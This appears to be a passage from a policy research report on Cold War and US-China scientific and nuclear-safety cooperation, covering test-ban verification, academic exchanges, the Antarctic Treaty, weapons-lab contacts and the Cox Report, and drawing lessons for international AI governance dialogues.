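van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the accusations to the way American analysts allowed for differences in rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal at the Soviet site. Formulas cited by Richards and Zavales show the size of the effect. Magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for Semipalatinsk. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude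 of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to 470 kilotons. In 1977 American analysts adopted only about half the correction that the data suggested. By these formulas, half the correction would still make the test look like about 265 kilotons.

Officials also misread the random error in these estimates. They put it at a factor of two, meaning that a 150-kiloton explosion would measure between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time, and told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had at most a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, so a government could not count on escaping detection. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Combining *n* independent methods, each with an error factor of *K*, gives an error factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*, so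 three methods would have cut it from 2 to about 1.5.

President Reagan preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX for measuring the yield of nuclear tests. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration claimed an error factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurement. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test both methods, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported.

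The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If that figure is right, the CORRTEX readings were 11–16% too high. This was within the method's claimed error, but seismic monitoring, which Washington distrusted, would have been more accurate.

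On 14 September the scientists repeated the exercise at Semipalatinsk. The White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). The American government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion, although Moscow had reportedly given permission.

The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, each country could take on-site measurements like those of CORRTEX or use seismic stations on the other's territory. It could also send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty in September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

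The experiment therefore helped remove an obstacle to a treaty that was already 16 years old. It also followed an improvement in relations, since Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the experiment around the time of the summit where they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Bucknall and colleagues' claim that the experiment helped advance arms control is reasonable for the threshold treaty, but hard to extend to other agreements.

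Van der Vink and Paine argue that the focus on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. The method requires a cable beside a bomb whose location is known in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests. Paine had worked on the House's proposal to halt testing and was not a neutral observer. However, Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitation as a virtue, because work on the method took up time that might otherwise go towards a ban. Technical cooperation can therefore let a government appear constructive while it avoids the agreement its rival wants.

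Measurement would be harder for AI testers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Washington and Moscow argued about compliance for more than a decade even though they had a physical quantity to measure.

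### Access to leaders

In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) attributes the scientists' influence largely to how the Soviet state was organised. A few leaders decided security policy, so outsiders found it hard to get a hearing, but anyone who persuaded those leaders could change policy quickly. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in 1984 and became a close adviser. In the United States, campaigners could approach any member of Congress but needed majorities in both chambers. Evangelista found that as the Soviet system opened up after 1989, campaigners there became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them adopted.

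In *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) accepts that such groups helped bring about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. But Velikhov's committee of scientists had begun meeting American colleagues in November 1983, and Soviet policy on testing changed only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Much the same scientists had the same American contacts under his predecessors, so their influence depended on a leader who wanted to hear them. Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, likewise argues that any persuasive explanation of the Cold War's end must give a prominent place to leaders, particularly Gorbachev and Reagan.

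A change in Soviet policy in 1987 shows how hard it is to separate scientists' influence from a leader's own choice. Gorbachev had refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan accepted limits on a planned missile shield. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, argued publicly that the shield would never be militarily significant and that Moscow should drop this condition. The Soviet leadership endorsed that view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. But Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had also urged him in a February memo to separate the two issues. Sakharov may have changed Gorbachev's mind or made it easier for him to do what he already intended.

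China also concentrates decisions on security among a few leaders, so if Evangelista's theory is right, a small number of Chinese scientists could have considerable influence on AI policy. Those leaders would need to trust the scientists already, and foreign organisers of dialogues have little control over whom the leaders trust.

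## Case histories of scientific exchange and political relations

The seismologists in the test-ban talks were working on a problem that a treaty depended on, but most scientific exchange between rivals has no such purpose. Governments let chemists, doctors and oceanographers visit each other's laboratories in the hope of broad spillover, meaning a general improvement in relations. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, political relations usually improved first and exchange expanded afterwards, which is the reverse of what we would expect if exchange improved relations.

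### The exchange agreement of 1958

American and Soviet leaders discussed wider contacts at a summit in Geneva in 1955. In January 1958 their governments signed the Lacy–Zarubin agreement on exchanges in culture, technology and education. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the agreement specified how long visits would last, how many people would go and even which Soviet cities they would see. The two countries' academies of sciences added their own agreement in 1959. According to the US National Research Council's history *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Soviet side mainly wanted technology, and the American side often held back technical visits to obtain the cultural ones it preferred.

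*Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958–1975* (Byrnes, 1976) found that the number of people exchanged followed political developments with a lag of about two years. Byrnes, a historian who took part in the exchanges, concluded that they had "reflected rather than directly affected" the major changes in relations. American visits peaked in 1964 and 1965, after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Academic exchanges shrank as the Vietnam War escalated, and in 1967 they were 30% below the average of the previous nine years. Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, began in 1969, but 1971 had the second-lowest number of American participants on record, and the number did not rise substantially until 1973.

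Part of this lag was administrative, since each agreement ran for about two years and someone had to choose the visitors and find places for them. The lag therefore doesn't prove that exchanges had no political effect. But détente began just after the worst years for exchange, so growth in exchange cannot explain it. Byrnes points instead to Soviet fighting with China on the Ussuri river in 1969, the winding down of the Vietnam War, and Moscow's need for Western technology.

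Political tensions also affected individual scholars. Harvard's first visiting professor arrived in Leningrad in May 1960, just after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The university there refused to receive him, and he met no scholars.

The exchanges nevertheless survived every crisis of their first 17 years and slowly took on new forms, such as summer courses for language teachers in 1963 and joint research in the 1970s. Byrnes thinks the earlier visits helped create the atmosphere for that research. This is evidence that the exchanges deepened over time, although the timing depended largely on politics.

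### The agreements of 1972 and Apollo–Soyuz

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the American and Soviet governments signed agreements on science and technology, the environment, medicine and space. By 1974 they had eleven such agreements. President Nixon made the spillover hypothesis official policy, telling Congress that habits of cooperation would give both countries a "steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". The ABM Treaty already counted against part of this hypothesis, since the two leaders signed it at the same summit, before any of the new projects had begun.

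*A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* (1975), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the science and environment agreements had mostly produced meetings about how to cooperate, and that the information exchanged so far had been "of little technical benefit to the United States". After 18 months, the two sides had still not agreed who would pay visitors' travel costs. The report accepted that it was too early to expect scientific achievements, and that political considerations might justify an exchange of knowledge that favoured the Soviet Union.

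NASA recounts that American and Soviet engineers settled the outline of a joint flight in April 1972, in time for the agenda of the Moscow summit that May. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz, and the crews spent two days working together in orbit.

Jenks (2021), in *U.S.-Soviet Handshakes in Space and the Cold War Imaginary*, studies the Apollo-Soyuz flight as a "catalyst" for détente. The dates support only a weak version of this claim, because the main arms agreements of détente were already three years old. Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, signed the Helsinki accords on European security two weeks after the docking, but diplomats had been negotiating them since 1973. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project, more cautiously describes the mission as a reflection of improved relations.

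The Apollo-Soyuz flight did not even lead to a second joint flight for twenty years. *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)* (2023), an article on a spaceflight history site, describes talks about docking an American space shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station. The United States put off signing until after the 1976 election. The two sides agreed on the mission in May 1977, but in September 1978 NASA announced that talks had ended pending a government review. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the State Department advised dropping joint piloted missions altogether.

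Shuttles began docking with the Russian station Mir in 1995. Astronomy's *Apollo-Soyuz mission* reports that the 1975 flight is now credited with helping to make this possible. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a study for Congress, attributes the new programme to political rapprochement and says such a programme was unimaginable only a few years earlier. These explanations can both be right. The shuttles docked using a later version of a mechanism that Soviet engineers had designed for Apollo–Soyuz, although GAO had warned in 1975 that the shuttle would not be compatible with the system. The shared engineering helped, but it could not be used until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

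### Cuts after Afghanistan

In January 1980, a month after invading Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the record of a House Committee on Science and Technology hearing that month, includes remarks introducing a bill to limit scientific exchanges in response. In February the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia, workshops and new projects for six months, then extended the suspension until 1985. It let scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to make individual visits. Visits under the academies' programme fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, but the National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the programme's American sponsor.

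Politics had a clearer effect on the government programmes. A declassified status report in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* states that activity under the surviving agreements was less than 20% of its 1979 level. It attributes the decline to American responses to the invasion, to martial law in Poland and to the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in 1983. The decline varied widely between fields.

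| Agreement | American participation in 1982 as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% |
| Transportation | 50% |
| Environment | 45% |
| Agriculture | 21% |
| Science and technology | 11% |
| World oceans | 5% |
| Energy | 0% |

Some of the lowest figures partly reflect the US decision to let the energy and the science and technology agreements expire in mid-1982. Even so, a harmless subject did little to protect an exchange, since oceanography almost stopped while atomic energy kept three-quarters of its participants. Much of the atomic work was particle physics, to which Soviet theorists and accelerators could contribute.

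According to the same file, Washington had kept the agreements in place so that activity could expand "if the political situation should warrant". Another paper recommended reviving visits on health, housing and the environment to signal to Moscow and the American public that Washington was serious about dialogue. In these documents, officials treat scientific cooperation as a way to express a policy that leaders have chosen for other reasons, as the better-politics account predicts.

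Nixon's vested interest did develop, but in American agencies that dealt with fisheries, hospitals and pollution and had no say over the response to an invasion. The paper describes these agencies as eager to renew cooperation, and one oceanographic cruise on a Soviet ship had saved its American sponsor about $1.25 million.

One kind of contact grew because relations were bad. Leading members of the American and Soviet academies feared a nuclear war, so they set up regular private meetings on arms control, starting in January 1982. The American academy exempted these meetings from its suspension. It restored its wider programme in 1985, partly because its contacts with the Soviet academy had become too weak to give it any hope of helping persecuted scientists. Larger exchanges followed Gorbachev's reforms. *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*, in The Scientist, quotes the American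 academy's president, Frank Press, as saying that the reforms visibly influenced the talks on a new five-year agreement.

### What the official reviews found

During the 1970s and early 1980s, American agencies, congressional committees and academies produced more than 25 evaluations of scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union. According to the National Research Council, their findings were broadly consistent. The best projects had specific aims and partners of similar ability, while funding that rose and fell with politics did a lot of damage. One academy panel surveyed more than 100 American participants in 1977 and concluded that they had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, but that keeping up with Soviet science was worth the imbalance. Carey's *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of a book-length evaluation of the 1972 science and technology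 agreement, reports that a few of the agreement's 11 working groups achieved respectable results, several had little to show, and some had barely started when the agreement ended.

Critics of the exchanges included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, which argued that Soviet scientists came mainly to learn about technology they could use in weapons. A second academy panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had sometimes given exchange visitors assignments to gather information, but that universities and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the technology it acquired. Americans could also benefit from the exchanges. According to the Reagan Library file, an American participant in a joint project on concrete used what he had learned to win a contract for building missile bases.

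These reviews cover scientific benefits and leaks at length, but the summary of their findings includes nothing about whether the exchanges changed either government's policy.

### The Antarctic Treaty

The best case for spillover is the Antarctic Treaty, which dates from the same period as Lacy–Zarubin. During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries made coordinated observations of the Earth. Twelve of those countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ran research stations in Antarctica. In December 1959 the same twelve signed the treaty, which bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent, protects scientific research there, and lets each of them inspect the others' stations at any time.

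Seven of the twelve countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party. Chile had proposed freezing the legal dispute in 1948, and the United States had suggested some form of international control, but neither proposal led to an agreement. Scientists planning the Geophysical Year then needed to put stations on disputed land. At a meeting in Paris in 1955, the national delegations agreed that nothing done for research would affect anyone's claims. The arrangement worked for 18 months, and the treaty made it permanent.

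The Geophysical Year also brought Soviet stations to Antarctica, so a settlement without the Soviet Union was no longer practical. When President Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate in May 1958, he cited the success of the scientific programme and the wish to continue it as a reason. The technical work came before the decision to seek a treaty, the leader who made that decision cited the work, and earlier attempts without it had failed. No other case in this section meets all three tests. The outcome was adjacent spillover because the treaty used the programme's members and working rules, but it reached further into sovereignty and arms control than adjacent spillover usually does.

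The Antarctic Treaty could be so extensive because governments gave up so little by signing it. Nobody lived in Antarctica, nobody had found minerals there worth extracting, and neither superpower needed it for defence. Countries with territorial claims did not have to renounce them. The Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspection of its Antarctic stations while it was arguing with the United States over a handful of inspections a year on Soviet territory.

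The Geophysical Year had a very different result in space, where the stakes were high. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites as part of it, and the Soviet Union did so first with Sputnik in October 1957. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, writes that the programme helped set the stage for the space race. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, so scientific cooperation did not slow the competition. In AI, the closest equivalent to the Antarctic Treaty would be a ban on something that neither government yet wants to do.

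### The space station after 2014 and 2022

The International Space Station shows that cooperation can last a long time without spreading to other areas. Russia joined the project in 1993, when relations were good. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. By then the United States had retired its shuttles and could send astronauts into orbit only on Russian spacecraft. When Washington imposed sanctions, the Russian official in charge of space policy mocked this dependence.

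Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of its scientific work with the West, including a Mars rover it was building with Europe, but cooperation on the International Space Station continued. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats, and that autumn an American flew on a Soyuz and a Russian flew on a SpaceX capsule. The Russian part of the station provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American part supplies much of the electricity, so neither country could easily run it alone.

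This cooperation did not help even with closely related questions. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In April 2024, it vetoed a United Nations resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored, against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The station's crews and engineers kept working together throughout. At most, this is a case of deepening, and mutual dependence explains it better than trust does.

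### China and the United States, 1966–1979

Relations with China began the same way but ended differently. The main study, *An 'exceedingly delicate undertaking'* by the historian Pete Millwood (2021), uses the papers of the committee that the American academy and two partner organisations launched in 1966 to restore contact with Chinese scientists. The committee avoided politics at first. Its members wrote to Chinese colleagues and praised their work on insulin, but they made no progress, and by 1971 the committee had cut its staff's hours to a quarter.

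Political decisions ended the deadlock. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team, and two American scientists on their way to North Vietnam asked to visit too. Beijing admitted them partly because they had links to a scientists' group that criticised American policy. After Henry Kissinger visited secretly in July 1971 and Nixon visited in February 1972, the White House pressed China to deal with the academy's committee instead. It offered security and funding for the first Chinese scientific delegation only if the committee was a host. That delegation arrived in November 1972, and by the end of 1973 the committee had been involved in 14 visits.

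The exchanges then stopped growing. The committee received seven Chinese delegations in 1975 and sent five to China, much as in 1973. It wanted longer visits, fieldwork and student exchanges, but China refused. American officials told the scientists to remember the larger political purpose. Beijing would not admit delegations of China specialists, so the committee sent specialists as translators with other delegations, even one studying wheat. It had more success when it retaliated. After it postponed two Chinese visits planned for 1976, Beijing agreed to equal numbers for 1977.

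In June 1977 Chinese Vice Premier Ji Dengkui told a visiting American delegation that scientific cooperation could not expand until the two governments established formal diplomatic relations, known as normalisation. This is one of the clearest statements in these cases that political progress had to come before wider scientific cooperation.

The committee responded by offering science as an incentive for a political agreement. It had argued in a March paper that better exchanges would signal progress and be a step towards normalisation. Michel Oksenberg, the White House's lead adviser on China and a longtime participant in the committee's work, drew heavily on the paper. The committee's chair, the seismologist Frank Press, had by then become President Carter's science adviser. In July 1978 Press led to Beijing the largest delegation of American science officials ever sent abroad, and offered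 cooperation between government laboratories in fields from agriculture to space. Carter later said that Press telephoned at 3 a.m. to ask if China could send 5,000 students, and that he told Press it could send 100,000.

In December 1978 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, agreed to normalise relations with the United States even though it would continue to sell arms to Taiwan. Millwood judges that Deng probably would not have agreed without the committee's campaign. In a later book chapter, *Political Science* (2022), he calls diplomacy about science central to the agreement.

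The evidence for influence on American strategy is strong, because Millwood can trace the idea from a scientists' paper to the officials who used it. The evidence about Deng's decision is weaker. He wanted the technology, and had asked President Ford about advanced computers in 1975. But he also wanted support against the Soviet Union, which signed an alliance with Vietnam a month before the deal. Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two governments saw scientific cooperation as a way to balance against Moscow together. Millwood could reply that the Soviet threat had existed throughout the 1970s without producing an agreement, but Deng was not in power for that whole period.

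This is the only case here in which general scientific cooperation probably contributed to a broad political outcome. Deng was attracted by the prospect of far more access than five years of visits had given him. Trust does not explain the outcome, since those visits had mostly produced quarrels about who was benefiting. As with Euratom and the common market in 1957, one side wanted cooperation enough to make a concession for it. To repeat this with AI, the United States would have to offer something China badly wants, such as the advanced chips that US export controls now restrict.

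### The science agreement and its renewal

Carter and Deng signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology on 31 January 1979. Pan describes it in the *Foreign Service Journal* as the first major agreement between the US and Chinese governments after they established relations. Visits increased sharply afterwards, and the agreement came to cover fields from particle physics to nuclear safety, including work between nuclear laboratories.

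The two governments renewed the agreement every few years until 2018, but by 2023 many in Congress saw it as a way for China to acquire American technology. Washington agreed only to two six-month extensions, then let it lapse in August 2024. In December 2024 the two governments signed a five-year version that covers only basic research between government bodies. It adds protections for researchers' safety and rules on sharing data, and it excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the American government defines to include AI. This was spill-back after 45 years of joint work, and it removed AI, the field in which advocates now hope technical cooperation will lead to wider agreements.

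### The climate talks

American and Chinese officials have tried harder to cooperate on climate change than on any other subject, despite their rivalry. In 2009 they set up a joint research centre on clean energy. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced national emissions targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's would peak around 2030. Nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

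The technical work came first, and the joint announcement made Paris easier because each country could no longer use the other's inaction as an excuse. This is a good example of one agreement helping another in the same field. It is less clear that joint research led to the announcement. Severe air pollution had given China its own reasons to burn less coal, and the same summit produced agreements on trade, visas and military contacts, which suggests the leaders wanted a successful meeting.

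American officials hoped to protect the climate talks from other disputes. In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. The two governments still issued a joint declaration that November. On 5 August 2022, three days after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, landed in Taiwan, Beijing suspended the talks along with seven other channels, mostly on military matters and crime. Xi and President Biden agreed to resume the climate talks that November. The next major joint statement, which covered methane and renewable energy, came a year later, just before another summit. The Trump administration withdrew from the Paris Agreement again in 2025.

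Beijing could suspend the climate talks because Washington wanted them and China lost little by stopping. Either partner in the space station, by contrast, would have damaged its own programme by leaving. An AI dialogue is closer to the climate talks in this respect. If one government shows that it wants the dialogue, the other can withhold it in the next dispute.

### People who later hold office

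Defenders of exchange reply that a few years is too soon to look for results, because students and young scientists take decades to reach positions of power. Their best example is Alexander Yakovlev, who spent a year at Columbia University from 1958 in the first group of students under the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, and by 1987 was advising Gorbachev on arms control. Pan gives similar examples from China, where nuclear specialists who had trained in the United States took senior posts and introduced American safety practices.

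The National Research Council goes further, writing that scientific cooperation "undoubtedly contributed to the eventual unraveling of the Soviet Union". In its account, Soviet visitors saw open debate and personal computers in ordinary offices, and began to doubt their own system. This is plausible, but "undoubtedly" is too strong, because the evidence is largely recollections and the Council ran some of the exchanges it describes.

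The examples also have a selection problem. The Soviet government sent people it already trusted, so many of them were likely to rise anyway. Another student in Yakovlev's group, Oleg Kalugin, was a KGB officer who later ran the agency's foreign counter-intelligence. Yakovlev published fierce attacks on American policy for years after returning home, and later spent a decade as ambassador to Canada, which may have influenced him more than Columbia did. A fair test would compare exchange students with similar people who stayed at home, which is impossible with only a few famous cases.

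Even if the defenders are right, the Soviet exchanges took almost thirty years to produce results and depended on a reformer coming to power. A Chinese government that accepts the National Research Council's account of the Soviet collapse also has good reason to restrict such exchanges. Press's career is a more practical example. He attended the Geneva Conference of Experts in 1958, led seismologists to China in 1974, and was in the White House in 1977, where he could use what he had learned about the Chinese government's aims.

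## Case histories of narrow safety cooperation between rivals

A government has a selfish reason to make its rival's weapons safer, because an unauthorised detonation or a misread manoeuvre could start a war that neither side wants. Many proposals for AI safety cooperation rely on the same reasoning, which makes these cases closer comparisons than student exchanges or joint space flights. Several of these arrangements worked and lasted for decades, but they led mostly to more cooperation on preventing accidents.

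### Locks for nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks inside nuclear weapons. The soldiers who guard a weapon do not have its code until senior leaders release it. The first American versions, which went into weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses and sit so deep inside it that removing them would ruin the weapon.

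Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared four American decisions about whether to share such safeguards.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Earlier contact between specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Occasional meetings | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Restricted | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
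| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |

Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A basic lock requires little of it. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech, partly hoping that Moscow would adopt something similar. Soviet engineers could use the idea to design their own locks without showing an American a Soviet warhead.

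A complex lock has to fit the warhead it protects, so engineers on both sides have to discuss how their weapons work. The Americans might reveal how to defeat their own locks, while the recipients might reveal their warheads' weaknesses or install a device with a hidden switch that lets Washington disable the warheads. Ding finds that specialists could handle these risks only after regular technical work had built enough trust between them. American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, and in December 1994 their governments signed an agreement that let them exchange information on warhead safety and security.

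Four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact from the effects of other circumstances. In 1994, Russia was short of money and no longer an avowed enemy, and the United States was already paying to secure Russian weapons. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave American lawyers grounds to object to cooperation. China is a better comparison than Pakistan because it joined the treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power.

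Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives an account that complicates the Chinese case. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, an earlier director, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. Hecker recounts that Agnew brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, and that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The refusal is consistent with Ding's theory, since specialists had been in contact for only a few years, but the department's stated reason was legal.

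If Ding is right, contact between specialists helps rivals move from simple safety cooperation to more demanding kinds. But none of the four cases is evidence that safety cooperation leads to wider governance agreements. The Soviet Union learned about American locks for nuclear weapons in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, and both countries kept building weapons. Russia accepted American help with nuclear security for about two decades, then ended most of it in late 2014, months after annexing Crimea.

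### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In 1984, American laboratories began training Chinese scientists in nuclear safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material. By July 1994, five of these scientists had completed long visits, and Hecker credits this group with founding China's safeguards system. China's weapons designers also wanted contact. In 1990, they showed five Americans their test site and their main laboratory at Mianyang, although they knew that only two were weapons scientists; the other three worked with American intelligence.

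Hecker visited Mianyang in October 1994. He and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mostly through strict procedures. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. Hecker (2026) recommended that the laboratories work together on basic science, the conversion of defence industries, control of nuclear materials, and weapon safety. He wanted to start with basic science because he thought that was the best way to build trust.

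The State Department approved cooperation only on non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised the work. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. But most of this work involved China's civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost its close ties to China's weapons designers.

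This history weakens Ding's conclusion somewhat. American and Chinese weapons specialists had little regular contact in the 1990s, partly because American officials would not allow more. Those officials' distrust of China could explain both the lack of contact and the decision to withhold complex locks. Ding could answer that American officials had been nearly as suspicious of Russia, and that contact with Russian scientists still made a difference once they permitted it.

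The contacts did not make China's weapons programme transparent either. During Hecker's week in Mianyang, his hosts' colleagues tested a device for a new generation of warheads, and he knew nothing about it. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the cooperation programme did not persuade it to do so. Chinese scientists had told Hecker in 1994, before the programme began, that China would sign after a few more tests.

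### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee then broadened its inquiry to nuclear espionage. Its report, completed in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The report also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). China responded by breaking off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

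The committee had some grounds for concern. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information about six other warheads. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in 1999 and found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. The panel judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

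The evidence does not connect the theft to the laboratory programme. The informant came forward a year before the first workshop, so the workshops cannot have been the source, though earlier visits could have been. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the charges of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, with mishandling restricted data but never with spying. Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the conditions of Lee's detention. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report.

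Hecker thinks the United States lost more than it protected. It gave up one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons laboratories, along with early discussions of warhead safety and of how to verify a test ban. The Jeremiah panel had pointed out that scientific contacts could help with weapons safety and control, and had asked for a separate assessment of their benefits and risks. Meanwhile, China continued the work with Russian weapons laboratories that it had begun in 1992, and was still doing so in 2020.

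Hecker's account also contains a stronger argument about leaks than Cox's. He believes Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in any particular secret. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along American lines, with powerful computers, large experimental facilities and a graduate school that had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Hecker now considers them competitive with American laboratories in most of the technology for maintaining warheads without testing. Visitors and the many Chinese scientists who trained at American universities could have learned much of this legally, from conversations and published research, so rules against sharing classified information would not have stopped them. AI safety researchers who explain how they organise their testing could help a rival in the same way.

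The programme did not resume when political relations improved. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell called relations with China the best since Nixon's first visit, and both countries' laboratories wanted to resume work. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, and some of their relatives believed they had succeeded by stealing. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Obama administration did not provide the letter either.

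The exchange gave its opponents something to attack, and the resulting suspicion continued after the general relationship had recovered. This is closer to the harm account than to the better-politics account, under which we would expect the programme to return when relations improved.

### Civilian work and unofficial talks

Work with China's civilian nuclear agencies continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that together held 7 million curies of radioactive material. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on nuclear security outside Beijing. The center opened in March 2016. Thorpe describes how it trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to test equipment, detect intruders and intercept smuggled material.

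The centre is the best example in this history of cooperation deepening, since it applied at scale the methods that engineers had demonstrated in 1998. But the demonstration did not prompt the decision to build it. China committed to building it at President Obama's first Nuclear Security Summit in 2010, where several other countries promised similar centres. Hecker believes the projects together improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, because the weapons complex could learn from China's civilian institutes. But he acknowledges that Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, since they no longer have direct contact with it.

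After leaving Los Alamos, Hecker moved to Stanford University, which ran its own programme with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 until the pandemic halted it in early 2020. Brandt and Hecker divide it into three phases. The participants first analysed how to protect against nuclear and radiological terrorism, then acted out attacks with "dirty bombs" in planning exercises, and finally discussed North Korea. The participants largely avoided the problem of leaks by studying threats and what a security system would need to do, and leaving the equipment to each country.

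These meetings probably changed how some experts thought. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first regarded nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and several years of visits and workshops helped persuade them otherwise. There is much less evidence that the meetings influenced governments. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush to Joe Biden on North Korea's nuclear programme and concluded that his assessments had little effect on policy. He cites Brad Roberts's 2020 review of Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues with China, which found that the dialogues had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terms but had not produced lasting policy changes or greatly reduced mistrust.

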